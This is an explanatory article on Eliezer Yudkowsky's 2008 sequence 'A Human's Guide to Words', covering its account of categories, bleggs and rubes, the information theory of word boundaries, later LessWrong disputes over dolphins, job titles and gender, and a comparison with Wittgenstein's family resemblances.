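# Yudkowsky's "A Human's Guide to Words" and its reception

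## What does the sequence say about words and categories?

"A Human's Guide to Words" is a series of 28 blog posts about how categories work in the mind and how people go wrong when they treat definitions as free choices. Its author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an American writer and artificial intelligence researcher who founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The posts first ran on the group blog Overcoming Bias between 1 February and 6 March 2008. They moved to the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky launched a year later as a spin-off of that blog. In 2015 they became part of Book III of *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, a collection of his essays.

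The contents page for *A Human's Guide to Words* on Read the Sequences, a site that reprints the essays, lists the posts in their intended order. The first four posts cover logic and definition, followed by three on the psychology of categories and three built around an imaginary factory. Eleven posts on arguments over words follow, including those that introduce "taboo" (banning a disputed word) and object to counting dolphins as fish. The next four cover some mathematics. Two short posts, on mental imagery and on context-dependent words such as "left", come before the finale, which LessWrong's index page for the sequence recommends as a guide to the whole.

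That finale, *37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong*, is a numbered list of errors, most with a small example and a pointer to the post that explains it. It argues against the attitude "I can define a word any way I like", which Yudkowsky likens to driving over thin ice and turning the steering wheel at whim because no angle looks special. A stipulated definition cannot strictly be false, and Yudkowsky anticipates this objection by offering pedants a milder title at the start of the post, about using words "unwisely". Most of the errors on the list are errors of use, such as drawing a category's boundary in a bad place, which leads to bad guesses.

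### Definitions and guesses

A word's extension is the set of things it applies to. Its intension is the description or test that decides what it applies to. In *Extensions and Intensions*, Yudkowsky says the intension of a person's "tiger" concept is the neural pattern that checks incoming visual signals for tigers, and the extension is everything that person calls a tiger. A spoken definition captures neither in full. If a teacher points at one tiger, the pupil may take the word to mean "dangerous animal" or "yellow thing", and a pupil who hears only "dangerous yellow-black striped animal" may picture giant hornets. A definition works like a treasure map, directing people to the thing it names. Yudkowsky's example is the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's definition of lithium, a long laboratory recipe that produces a globule of the pinkish silvery metal.

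This already limits the freedom to define a word, because nobody can choose both its extension and its intension at once. If someone defines Mars as a huge red rocky sphere with a tenth of Earth's mass, they still have to find out whether the red light in the night sky fits that definition. If they instead point at the light and call it Mars, they have yet to learn whether it is a rock or the god of war.

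*The Parable of Hemlock* applies this to the syllogism "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal." A student of philosophy watches Socrates drink the poison and declares that his death is logically certain, because mortality is part of what "man" means. When Socrates stays standing, the student concludes with equal certainty that he was never a man. Both deductions are valid. But if mortality is part of the definition, no one can classify Socrates as a man until he has died, whatever his other traits, such as speaking good Greek, and by then the prediction is useless.

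Yudkowsky also makes the point in terms of probability. An observation supports a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The syllogism is valid in every possible world, including one where hemlock is a delicious treat, so its validity is not evidence that hemlock is poisonous. But if the last thirty people who wore clothes, spoke a language and drank hemlock soon fell over, an onlooker has good reason to expect the same of Socrates. Logic can then apply that generalisation to him, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the guesses it rests on.

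People make such guesses all the time, and a noun makes them harder to notice. *Words as Hidden Inferences* describes a sealed barrel with a hole large enough for a hand. Someone draws out 11 eggs, all blue, and 8 cubes, all red, then reaches in and feels another egg. It is probably blue. Yudkowsky gives no figure and remarks only that 19 draws is a small sample, but Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such problems, puts the chance at 12 in 13, or about 92 percent. Now suppose the person calls the blue eggs "bleggs" and the red cubes "rubes". On feeling a curved surface, the person thinks "a blegg" and no longer notices the remaining 8 percent of doubt. Yudkowsky accepts that people need to make such quick inferences, since anyone who reviewed the evidence before shouting "tiger" would be eaten. He objects when people make the inference and then describe it as a matter of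 definition.

Such guesses succeed because properties occur together. Yudkowsky imagines a "thingspace" in which every property is a dimension and every object is a point. Robins lie close to other robins and a little further from pigeons. Where properties occur together, the points form dense regions called clusters. *The Cluster Structure of Thingspace* describes the intension of "mother" as a glow in this space, brightest where genetics, birth and child-raising coincide and dimmer over egg donors.

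On this view, a verbal definition only has to get the listener to the right cluster. Plato's Academy is said to have defined a human as a featherless biped. Diogenes the Cynic reportedly responded by producing a plucked chicken, and the Platonists added "with broad nails" to the definition. Yudkowsky thinks the first version was good enough, because listeners knew which creatures the Academy meant and could go on to learn other things about them. *Similarity Clusters* describes even a dictionary as "a book of hints for matching verbal labels to similarity clusters".

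### Typical and less typical members

Psychologists have found that people treat some members of a category as more typical than others, whereas every member of a set with strict entry conditions would belong equally. People press a "true" button faster for "a robin is a bird" than for "a penguin is a bird", and they rate robins as better examples of birds. In *Typicality and Asymmetrical Similarity*, Yudkowsky cites a 1975 experiment by the psychologist Lance Rips as a case where this leads people astray. People in the experiment thought a disease was more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins.

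*What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* by Rein, Goldwater and Markman describes Rips's experiment. Participants imagined an island with a small set of bird or mammal species. Rips told them that one species had a contagious disease and asked what percentage of each of the other species would have it too. People estimated that 32 percent of the geese would have the disease if the sparrows had it, but only 17 percent if the eagles did. Sparrows and eagles are about equally similar to geese, so similarity alone cannot explain the gap. Sparrows are more typical birds than eagles, and people generalised further from them.

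Yudkowsky explains this by saying that people substitute similarity for probability, and that their judgments of similarity are asymmetric: subjects in another study rated Mexico as more similar to the United States than the United States to Mexico. *Necessity and Natural Categories* (Rips, 2001) offers an explanation that doesn't require asymmetric similarity. It says people consider both how similar the two species are and how typical the first one is of the whole group. On this account, a disease in cows seems more likely to spread to bats than a disease in bats to cows because cows are typical mammals, so people treat what happens to them as evidence about mammals in general.

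Yudkowsky's suspicion that this lopsided judgement reflects a bias looks reasonable. For simple conditional probabilities, the chance that ducks are sick given that robins are, divided by the chance that robins are sick given that ducks are, equals the prior chance for ducks divided by the prior chance for robins. The judgement is therefore coherent only for someone who already thought ducks were more likely to be sick, and the robin's being a more typical bird is no reason to think so. This argument fits Rips's question only loosely, since Rips asked about percentages within a species.

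Later work complicates the idea that people generalise from one fixed map of similarities. Rips concedes that the two-route model ignores what kind of property people are generalising, and cites experiments by Heit and Rubinstein in which this mattered a great deal. People extended a fact about livers to whales more readily from bears than from tuna, but the reverse was true for a fact about zigzag swimming. Rein and colleagues distinguished the best example of a category from the one closest to the average. For words such as "predator" and "guest", 46 students rated an ideal specimen a slightly better example than an average one (6.9 against 6.6 on an 11-point scale) but generalised more from the average one (6.1 against 5.2). This fits the cluster theory, in which the information comes from the dense middle of the cluster.

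Words like "predator" also fit poorly with the idea that categories are clusters in thingspace. Lions and spiders are both predators because of what they do to other animals, and they have little else in common. Rein and colleagues cite a count in which about half of the 100 most common English nouns name such roles or relations. One can add "hunts other animals" to thingspace as a further dimension, but a group that agrees on little besides that dimension is a poor example of a cluster. Yudkowsky's examples are nearly all birds, tigers and eggs, rather than roles or relations.

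### Bleggs and rubes

The factory example in *Disguised Queries* is central to the series. A new worker sorts objects from a conveyor belt, putting blue eggs (bleggs) in one bin and red cubes (rubes) in another. The worker soon notices that bleggs are also furred, flexible and opaque, while rubes are smooth, hard and slightly translucent. Then a purple egg arrives that is furred, flexible and opaque. It does not meet the official definition of a blegg because it is not blue, but Susan the Senior Sorter says without hesitation to put it in the blegg bin.

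Susan eventually mentions that the objects are sorted because bleggs contain vanadium ore and rubes contain palladium, and industry wants both metals. But containing vanadium doesn't work as a strict definition of "blegg" either, because only about 98 percent of ordinary-looking bleggs contain it, and the other 2 percent contain palladium. The vanadium share is 95 percent for purple bleggs and 92 percent for hard ones.

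Suppose the factory's scanner finds one of the 2 percent of bleggs that contain palladium. The object goes into the rube bin, because the bins are for sorting metal. But almost all bleggs glow faintly in the dark and almost no rubes do, and bleggs with palladium glow about as often as the rest. Anyone who wants to predict whether the object will glow should treat it as a blegg. The answer to "Is it a blegg?" therefore depends on whether the sorter cares about the metal or the glow. Yudkowsky calls this a disguised query, a question about category membership that stands in for a practical question about some other property. Whether a baby boy counts as a "man" likewise depends on whether the speaker wants to know if hemlock would harm him or if he would make a good husband. Heit and Rubinstein's findings about bears and tuna fit this analysis well, since people relied on different similarities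 for different questions.

In *Neural Categories*, Yudkowsky sketches two networks that could do the sorter's guessing, using five properties: colour, shape, texture, luminance and interior metal. Network 1 links every property directly to every other, which takes 10 connections. Network 2 links each property to a single central unit, which takes 5. For n properties, the first design needs n(n−1)/2 connections and the second needs n, so with 100 properties the first needs 4,950 and the second needs 100.

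Network 1 has no unit for "blegg". It learns by Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between units that are often active together. When it is given a furred, egg-shaped, reddish-purple object, activation passes back and forth until the network settles into a state that in effect predicts glow and vanadium. But it can settle slowly or not at all, and its loops count evidence twice, because a higher estimate for glow raises the estimate for vanadium, which raises the estimate for glow again. In Network 2, activation runs from the observed properties to a central unit and out to the unobserved ones in a single step.

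Network 2 is faster, but it cannot store some facts that Network 1 can. Suppose red objects never glow, although red furred objects resemble bleggs in every other way. Network 1 can store that as one strong negative link between colour and luminance, but Network 2 has no direct link between them. Neither network can easily store a fact about a combination, for instance that sea-blue colour or a spheroid shape on its own indicates vanadium, while the two together indicate palladium.

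Yudkowsky says that neither design is biologically realistic and guesses that the brain is closer to the second. A later commenter thought these assumptions about brains were dated and that the cortex was more like a sparsely connected Network 1. Another reader answered that both kinds of link exist, since a person who glimpses part of a label seems to think "Coke can" first and only then guess what the hidden side looks like.

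In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside*, Yudkowsky describes a glowing object that is blue, egg-shaped, furred, flexible and opaque, and contains palladium. (Item 14 of the 37 describes the same object. The palladium can look like a slip because ordinary bleggs contain vanadium.) The sorter knows every property of the object. In Network 1, those properties settle the value of every unit, so nothing remains to ask. In Network 2, the central unit can still take either value. A person whose brain works like Network 2 would know all the facts and still feel unsure whether the object is really a blegg.

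Yudkowsky thinks this happened with Pluto, when people argued over whether it was a planet even though astronomers knew its orbit, shape and mass. It also happens when people argue over whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound, though both sides can agree that the air vibrates and no one hears it. *Feel the Meaning* adds that the spoken word seems to run straight to the central unit, so the label and the concept feel like one thing. Whether Pluto is a planet then feels like a fact to look up rather than a result of how the mind is wired.

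This psychological claim is a conjecture. Yudkowsky starts from a familiar mistake and proposes a mechanism that would produce it, but reports no experiment that tests the mechanism. His conclusion about arguments doesn't depend on how the brain works: if two people agree on every property they care about, the label doesn't change any prediction. But it is hard to know whether their list of properties is complete. One reader of *Neural Categories* suggested that bleggs and rubes probably come from two distinct physical processes, perhaps geological ones, and that "is it really a blegg?" could mean "which process made this?" That is a factual question, and checking all the properties in Yudkowsky's example would not answer it.

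### The mathematics of a good boundary

If words exist to support guesses, we should be able to say when a category boundary is a good one, and Yudkowsky uses information theory to do this. An efficient code gives common messages short signals. A message with probability p ideally takes −log₂ p bits, so an event with an even chance takes 1 bit and a 1-in-1,024 event takes 10. Words also work best when the short ones refer to things people mention often. But a short phrase can then make a complex hypothesis sound simple. For example, "God did a miracle" uses only four words to make the complex claim that a universe-creating being suspended the laws of physics.

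Next comes the question of which groupings deserve a word at all. The entropy of a variable, H(X), is the average number of bits it takes to report its value. Mutual information measures how much two variables overlap:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

H(X,Y) is the average number of bits needed to report both together. If a belt carries equal numbers of bleggs and rubes, reporting an object's type takes 1 bit, and so does reporting its metal if the two metals are equally common. If type and metal were independent, reporting both would take 2 bits and the mutual information would be zero. With Susan's 98 percent, and assuming the same reliability for rubes, reporting both takes only about 1.14 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.86 bits. Learning that an object is a blegg therefore removes most of the uncertainty about which metal it contains.

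Yudkowsky's example of a bad word is "wiggin", defined as a person with green eyes and black hair. If green eyes don't make black hair more likely, and people with both have nothing else in common, the word doesn't support any inferences. Quotables' *batch (11)* (2018), a collection of quotations, includes his conclusion that even a reader who won't call the word a lie must admit that "it is surely an error". In the same passage, his rule for carving reality at the joints is to draw boundaries around regions of thingspace where probability is unusually dense.

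A second argument concerns the number of possible category boundaries. Ten yes-or-no properties allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, kinds of object. A concept can include or exclude each kind independently, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible concepts, a number with 309 digits. Specifying an arbitrary one takes 1,024 bits. If we allow only simple concepts that require, forbid or ignore each property, such as "blue and egg-shaped", there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, and 16 bits are enough to specify any one.

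A person who proposes an irregular category boundary has picked it from an astronomical number of possible ones and should explain how. Yudkowsky compares someone who gives no explanation to a detective who admits to having no evidence about a murder and then asks whether anyone has considered John Q. Wiffleheim as a suspect. The example in "37 Ways That Words Can Be Wrong" is a word for all humans except black people. If the speaker gives no reason for leaving them out, the listener can sensibly infer that the speaker has one and is withholding it. The argument depends on which properties one starts from, since a boundary that looks irregular in one vocabulary may be a single property in another.

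The last piece of mathematics is conditional independence, which determines when a label can stand in for everything else one knows. Two properties are conditionally independent if, once the category is known, learning one does not help predict the other. Naive Bayes is a classification method that assumes this for all the properties, and Network 2 is in effect a diagram of that method. The assumption makes the arithmetic easy, because one can multiply the evidence from each property.

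Suppose that 98 percent of bleggs and 2 percent of rubes are furred, so that fur is 49 times as common among bleggs, and that the same percentages are blue. Starting from even odds, multiplying the two ratios gives odds of 49 × 49, or 2,401 to 1, that a blue, furred object is a blegg. But if the fur itself supplies the colour, so that every furred object is blue and every blue object is furred, colour adds no information once the fur is known, and the correct odds are still 49 to 1. Multiplying puts the chance of error at 1 in 2,402, when it is actually 1 in 50.

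In Yudkowsky's factory example, the condition holds for glow and metal but not for colour and metal. Bleggs that contain palladium glow about as often as the others, so a sorter who knows that an object is a blegg learns nothing more about its glow from the metal. But 98 percent of ordinary bleggs contain vanadium, compared with 95 percent of purple ones. A sorter who classifies a purple egg as a blegg and then forgets its colour will overestimate the chance of vanadium by three percentage points.

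## How did it change arguments on LessWrong, and what did readers dispute?

Yudkowsky advises people who get stuck arguing over a word to stop using it. He calls this "taboo", after a Hasbro party game in which one player gets another to guess a word such as "baseball" without saying it or related words like "bat" and "pitch". He would describe baseball as a group conflict in which people hit a thrown spheroid with a long wooden cylinder and then run between four safe positions.

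### Banning the disputed word

Two characters in the series, Albert and Barry, disagree about whether a tree that falls in a deserted forest makes a sound. If neither can use the word "sound", Albert has to say that the tree causes acoustic vibrations, and Barry that it causes no auditory experience. Each can accept the other's claim, so they were having a verbal dispute, one that arose only because they disagreed about what a word means. If they then disagreed about "acoustic vibrations", they could ban that phrase too and talk about pressure waves in a material medium, and after that about the wave equation.

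The method can also uncover a disagreement that a shared word hides. Suppose Albert and Barry both say that Socrates is human, but Albert means that hemlock will kill him and Barry means that it won't. Once they ban "human" and say what they expect to see after Socrates drinks the hemlock, they make opposite predictions and can find out who is right. In 2008, Yudkowsky guessed that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence (AI) within thirty years. He thought they might find they expected quite different things if they had to describe AI without words like "computers" or "think".

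When people argue about free will, Yudkowsky would have them describe what they think people have or lack without using "free will", "choose", "decide" or "responsible", and without coining a new word as a substitute. He says most philosophers would tell them to define free will instead, and he admits that his method takes more effort than giving a definition.

A short phrase can replace "sound", but some words are much harder to do without. People know far more about dolphins than they could list, and the word "dolphin" lets them refer to all of it at once. Tabooing a word can show that an argument is only about that word, but people still have to decide which words to keep, and LessWrong's readers argued about that for years.

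### Dictionaries, definitions and connotations

In the series, Yudkowsky also objects to using definitions to win arguments. Dictionary editors record how people use words, and it isn't their job to discover which things belong together. His example in *Where to Draw the Boundary?* (2008) is that people needed science to realise that one word should cover both breathing and fire.

Yudkowsky is equally suspicious of the phrase "by definition". Someone might argue that Socrates is human by definition because he has two legs and no feathers. Nobody disputes those features, and the speaker probably cares about something else, such as whether hemlock will kill Socrates, which a definition can't show.

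The series invents the word "wiggin" to show how a speaker can use a definition to sneak in a connotation. Suppose the dictionary defines a wiggin as someone with green eyes and black hair, but people also associate wiggins with crime. A speaker points out someone's green eyes and black hair, calls him a wiggin and warns that he will steal the silverware, although the definition supports only the label. One early reader thought "art" worked in a similar way, because people who ask whether a video game can be art often want to know whether it deserves respect.

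Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, developed these ideas in two LessWrong essays. "Diseased Thinking" (2010) treats the question of whether obesity is a disease as a disguised query. People who ask it usually want to know whether obese people deserve sympathy or blame and whether doctors should treat them. They can consider those questions directly. "The Noncentral Fallacy" (2012) is about arguments that put something in a category so that people will react to it as they would to a typical member. For example, Martin Luther King was technically a criminal because he broke the law, but the usual reasons for disliking criminals don't apply to him.

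### How far the habits spread

*Situating the Contributions of LessWrong to the Philosophy of Language* (Reason, 2021) lists tabooing one's words among the norms of discussion that LessWrong developed after the series. The site also has a reference page on "rationalist taboo". More than 120 later posts and comments link to *Where to Draw the Boundary?*, the most recent from July 2025. A few are on the Effective Altruism Forum rather than LessWrong. The series' closing list of 37 errors has 253 points from readers' votes.

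These citations, votes and testimony show that people kept reading the series and referring to it, but not whether it improved anyone's arguments. Testing that would require comparing similar disputes with and without the taboo rule, and checking whether people who used the rule resolved more of their disputes or merely stopped arguing.

Zack M. Davis warned in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that the series' ideas can also make arguments worse, because people who learn that words have no built-in meanings can use this to dismiss any claim they dislike. In Davis's example, someone arrives half an hour after the agreed time and says that whether they were late depends on where one draws the boundary of "late".

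### Whales and borders

Yudkowsky himself thought that some category boundaries are mistakes. He imagines a word, "electromugnetism", that covers lightning, compasses and hypnosis (which Franz Mesmer called "animal magnetism") but not light. Anyone who asks how electromugnetism works will struggle, because hypnosis has a different cause from lightning and compasses, while light belongs with them. He makes much the same argument about the old practice of counting dolphins as fish. A clever arguer might say that salmon, guppies, sharks, dolphins and trout are just a list, and that a list can't be wrong. Yudkowsky tells this person to "stop playing nitwit games" and admit that dolphins don't belong on it.

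Readers objected at once. One asked for a word for red flowers because their color mattered more to that reader than their taxonomy. Another wrote that nobody can judge how useful a definition is without saying what it is for.

In *The Categories Were Made For Man, Not Man For The Categories*, Alexander (2014) turned that objection into a full argument. He imagines a time traveller telling King Solomon that a whale is a *behemah*, like a cow, and not a *dag*, like a herring. Solomon answers that *dag* are finned creatures that swim in the sea. He wants to know which ministry should manage whale oil, and the Ministry of Dag has the ships, so he doesn't care that whales have tiny hairs. Alexander thinks no fact settles whether a whale is a fish, though he agrees that it would be false to say whales are as closely related to herring as salmon are.

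He compares categories to national borders. An official dividing Israel from Palestine could draw a stupid border, such as a perfect circle, but not a false one. Countries also accept odd borders for good reasons. Turkey, for example, kept a tiny plot inside Syria because it contained the tomb of an ancestor of the Ottoman Turks. Similarly, a category of "fish" containing herring, dragonflies and asteroids would be stupid because it would serve no purpose.

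Davis partly agrees, replying that ancient sailors had good reason to want a word that covered both salmon and dolphins, because the two share a habitat and a body shape. Someone who hears that a dolphin lives in water can correctly guess that it has fins. But guessing that dolphins lay eggs, as about 97 percent of known fish species do, would be wrong. Dolphins are close to fish on some of thingspace's dimensions and to mammals on others.

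According to Davis, people can choose which dimensions to look at based on their values, but the clusters they find along those dimensions are matters of fact. A political map may leave out every mountain because its users don't need them. But if a mapmaker leaves Everest off a map of mountains because a sister died climbing it, the map becomes less useful for finding mountains.

Davis supports this with a numerical example. One kind of object typically scores 1, 2 and 3 on three properties, and another scores 2, 4 and 6. Suppose someone gives both kinds one name but promises to keep predicting 4 and 6 for the other two properties whenever the first score is 2. If the two kinds are equally common, a person using the merged category would predict the averages for those properties, 3 and 4.5. Anyone who still predicts 4 and 6 is using the old categories, whatever they call them. The example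 shows that a good predictor needs both concepts, but Davis accepts that it doesn't show which of them should get the everyday word.

Davis argued in a later memoir, *If Clarity Seems Like Death to Them*, that the border analogy fails for a similar reason. People use categories to guess an object's colour from its shape, but nobody uses a town's longitude to guess its country and then the country to guess its latitude.

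### The price of an inflated title

Davis also calculated the harm done by a badly drawn category. In a sequel to the blegg factory story, a sorter asks for a promotion and becomes Vice President of Sorting, with the same tasks, supervisor and pay of $9.50 an hour. Bob, the boss, says the title deceives nobody because everyone knows what it does and doesn't mean.

In a hypothetical job market, titles match pay perfectly until companies copy Bob and give half of the low-paid jobs a grand title.

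| Pay | Title | Share of jobs before | Share of jobs after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Low | High | 0 | 1/3 |
| High | High | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Pay alone takes about 0.918 bits to report, and so does title, both before and after the change. At first each one reveals the other, so their mutual information (how much learning one tells you about the other) is also 0.918 bits. Afterwards there are three equally common kinds of job, and reporting pay and title together takes log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. The mutual information falls to

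0.9183 + 0.9183 − 1.5850 ≈ 0.252 bits.

A job-seeker who saw a high title could once be sure of high pay, and now has only an even chance of it.

The loss is this large because so many titles changed. If companies had inflated the titles of 1 percent of low-paid jobs instead of half, the mutual information in the same model would have fallen only to about 0.871 bits. The calculation shows that relabelling loses information, but not that the loss outweighs every benefit. It also measures only information about pay, and a new label that carries less information about one property can carry more about another.

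Davis later decided that mutual information was not quite the right measure, because it ignores how far off a wrong guess is. Suppose a number is equally likely to be any integer from 1 to 8, and a category narrows it to three possibilities. The entropy falls from 3 bits to about 1.58 whether those three are 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 5 and 8. But the average squared error of the best guess is about 0.7 in the first case and 8.2 in the second. Davis settled on squared error as the better test for categories that people use to estimate quantities.

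### The argument about gender

Much of this dispute was about transgender people. Alexander wrote his essay to answer the argument that rationalists, because they care about truth, must call a trans woman a man. Davis avoided the subject in the 2019 post, but in *Containment Thread on the Motivation and Political Context* called the post a "stealth reply" to Alexander and to a series of tweets by Yudkowsky.

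Those tweets date from November 2018, and Davis quotes them at length in *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning*. Yudkowsky wrote that people who change their names or ask for different pronouns are not lying. He added that "you're not standing in defense of truth" if you insist on one meaning for a word that someone has openly questioned. Davis thought this contradicted the series, in which Yudkowsky repeatedly denies that people can define a word any way they like. Bob's defence of the new job title borrows its wording from the same tweets.

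Alexander later clarified his position in a note added to his essay. In the note, which Davis dates to December 2019, he wrote that people should worry about their definitions because bad ones can confuse or deceive, that the world usually suggests only a few plausible boundaries, and that the penalties grow as people move away from them. Yudkowsky posted a clarification on Facebook in September 2020. By Davis's account, he wrote that he had meant to criticise only people who insist that a word just means one thing and that anyone who questions this is lying. Davis also quotes him as saying that someone is "being the bad guy" if they shut down the discussion by claiming they can define "woman" any way they want.

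Alexander's case is strongest where ordinary usage is already unsettled. People with androgen insensitivity syndrome can have Y chromosomes and female bodies, and he expects most people would class them as women. So chromosomes don't settle every case, even for people who think they do. People need some rule for the unclear cases, and the transgender movement proposes self-identification. Alexander had just admitted a suicidal transgender man to a psychiatric hospital, and he thought saving a life justified accepting "an unexpected man or two" inside a slightly odd category boundary.

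A reader called TekhneMakre argued that the inclusive meaning of "woman" also carries information. On this view, people who want others to treat them as women form a cluster that a word can refer to, because they have something in common, possibly including facts about how they developed.

Davis argues that anyone proposing a meaning for "woman" should explain what it helps people to predict or decide, but doesn't claim that the series proves trans women are not women. In Davis's view, making someone less sad is not that kind of reason, because changing a word doesn't change the fact that distresses them. Davis also argues that people sometimes need to talk about biological sex, for instance when deciding who competes in women's sport, and can't do so if the only available word has changed its meaning.

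The two sides disagree less about the philosophy than the length of their dispute suggests. Davis told TekhneMakre that the inclusive sense is fine where it causes no important confusion. "Water" sometimes includes ice and sometimes doesn't, and someone who asks for water and gets ice can explain which they meant. Davis's complaint is that many people refuse to allow the same explanation about "woman", which is a claim about manners and politics that no calculation about categories can settle.

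The dispute affected what LessWrong recommended. In May 2019, a draft of the site's FAQ listed Alexander's essay among his best. Davis objected, and Ruby Bloom, the moderator who wrote the draft, left it out. Readers were less receptive when Davis accused Yudkowsky and others of dishonesty. One commenter on *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* agreed with most of Davis's views on the issues but called those accusations "comically exaggerated". Davis noted that the post had a score of 8 from 97 votes. The 2019 post, which discussed only dolphins and job titles, has 125 points.

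### Are dolphins fish after all?

In June 2021 Nate Soares, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tweeted that it took staggering "definitional gymnastics" to believe that dolphins aren't fish. According to *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins* (Davis, 2021), Soares argued that if "fish" means every descendant of the last common ancestor of all the obvious fish, then dolphins are fish, but so are frogs, birds and people. He took this as a reason to stop defining "fish" by ancestry and let it mean animals that swim, as it probably once did.

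Davis was happy for people to use the word that way, but objected that Soares also wanted to abolish the narrower meaning, which millions of people use. Yudkowsky had retweeted the thread, and Davis asked why a view Yudkowsky had called a nitwit game in 2008 was now acceptable.

Soares replied that the thread was half a joke and that he largely agreed with Davis's points. He still endorsed one part, a warning to "be wary of those who say they are here to refine your concepts", because some of those people have come to steal the concepts. He also said that the thread was not a veiled comment on gender and that this reading hadn't occurred to him. When pressed on what had changed since 2008, he said he had noticed that sea animals form a cluster of their own and had stopped believing that ancestry is the one true way to classify living things.

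Davis defended classifying animals by ancestry at more length that September in *Blood Is Thicker Than Water*. Davis argued that an animal's genes influence all its other features, so classifying by ancestry helps people predict things they weren't thinking about when they drew the boundary. Dolphins have eyelids, nurse their young and sleep with half their brain at a time. Knowing only that an animal has fins and swims tells people little else about it. Davis also denied that pedants invented the distinction between dolphins and fish after they learned about evolution. Aristotle listed fishes and cetaceans (whales and dolphins) as separate groups in the fourth century BCE, because he had noticed how different they were.

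This is a good argument for having the word "mammal", but ancestry alone can't justify "fish", because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon. Davis accepts that "fish" leaves out some descendants of the first fish, but answers that "monkey" and "reptile" are useful words even though they leave out apes and birds. Land animals changed so much that it makes sense to have a word for the relatives that stayed in the water. This defence depends on overall similarity as well as ancestry, so it leaves more room for judgement.

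The philosopher of biology John Dupré had raised the same problem in "Are Whales Fish?" (1999). He argued that the discovery that whales are mammals doesn't by itself show that they aren't fish, because "fish" is an everyday category rather than a scientific one.

Soares eventually offered a reading of the 2008 passage that fits this. He takes Yudkowsky to be criticising someone who uses "fish" to predict traits like bone structure and how an animal breathes, finds that dolphins don't fit, and then insists the list was right all along. A person who only wanted a word for animals that swim hasn't made that mistake.

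## How does it compare with Wittgenstein and other philosophy of language?

The idea that people can draw a word's boundary in different places for different purposes is much older than the argument about dolphins. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein made it part of a general attack on the search for definitions. His editors published the book, a series of short numbered remarks, two years after he died.

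### Apples, games and families

Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* opens with St Augustine's account of how he learned to talk. Wittgenstein finds in it the theory that every word has a meaning, which is the object the word stands for. He thinks this theory comes from thinking mainly of nouns like "table" and "bread". To show what it misses, he imagines a shopkeeper who is handed a slip that reads "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", finds "red" on a colour chart and counts aloud to five, taking out an apple at each number. He can do all this without asking what object "five" stands for. In section 43 Wittgenstein says more generally that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

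In section 65 of the *Philosophical Investigations*, an imagined critic complains that Wittgenstein has never said what all language has in common. Lois Shawver reprints his answer with a commentary in *Aphorism 65-69 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations*. Wittgenstein replies that all language need not have anything in common, and he uses games as an example. Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall neither wins nor loses. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but takes little skill, and the skill in tennis is unlike the skill in chess. Wittgenstein calls the likenesses among games family resemblances, because they overlap as build, eye colour and gait do among relatives. He compares such a concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre running its whole length.

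The critic might reply that games do share something, since each has at least one feature from the list. Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing with words. He accepts that people can draw a sharp boundary round "game" for a special purpose, but denies that they need one to use the word. In the same way, people were measuring gardens in paces long before anyone defined a pace as 75 centimetres.

Philosophers disagree about how much the example proves. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) quotes John Searle, who thinks typical competitive games do have something in common: each side tries to overcome obstacles that exist only for the sake of the game. It also quotes Hilary Putnam, who thinks Wittgenstein cared less about "game" than about big philosophical words like "language" and "reference". If Putnam is right, a good definition of competitive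 games would barely weaken Wittgenstein's argument. Colin McGinn, in *Against Family Resemblance*, complains that such an important idea rests on very few examples, since Wittgenstein applies family resemblance only to games, numbers and language itself.

### Where Yudkowsky agrees and where he doesn't

Wittgenstein and Yudkowsky both reject the assumption that a concept must have necessary and sufficient conditions, meaning a set of features found together in every member and in nothing else. Both also think language creates some philosophical problems. Wittgenstein described philosophy as a battle against "the bewitchment of our intelligence by means of language", and Yudkowsky's account of why people kept arguing about Pluto could serve as an example of this.

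However, a family resemblance is not quite the same as a cluster. Suppose a family has four equally common kinds of member, each with three of six possible features. The first has features 1, 2 and 3, the second has 2, 3 and 4, the third has 3, 4 and 5, and the fourth has 4, 5 and 6. Neighbours share two features, but the first and last kinds share none. In thingspace they form a chain with no dense centre. Someone who knows only that an object belongs to this family can be at most 75 percent sure whether it has any particular feature. By Yudkowsky's standard, that is a reason to consider splitting up the word for the family, whereas Wittgenstein sees nothing wrong with "game" as it is.

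Their accounts of meaning also start in different places, Yudkowsky's with one brain sorting objects and Wittgenstein's with what people do together. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008 and 1012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The earlier answers fit the pupil's rule as well as the teacher's, so they can't show which rule the pupil was following. Wittgenstein says that following a rule is a custom, and that a person who thinks he is obeying a rule may not be obeying it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein*, interpreters still disagree about whether he meant this as a sceptical argument that no fact settles what rule anyone is following.

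Suppose a sorter in the blegg factory starts putting hard purple eggs in the rube bin. Yudkowsky would ask how often those eggs contain palladium. By the figures in his story, they would usually contain vanadium, so the new habit would lead to worse predictions. Wittgenstein would ask how Susan and the other sorters use the word "blegg". A sorter could pass either test and fail the other, because a whole factory can share a habit that leads to bad predictions.

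Wittgenstein would also have objected to the series as philosophy. He wanted description to replace explanation, and he wrote that philosophy "may in no way interfere with the actual use of language". Yudkowsky explains people's confusion with a speculative theory about neural networks and then tells them which of their categories are mistakes. Wittgenstein's remarks give no grounds for telling a community of sailors that they were wrong to call dolphins fish.

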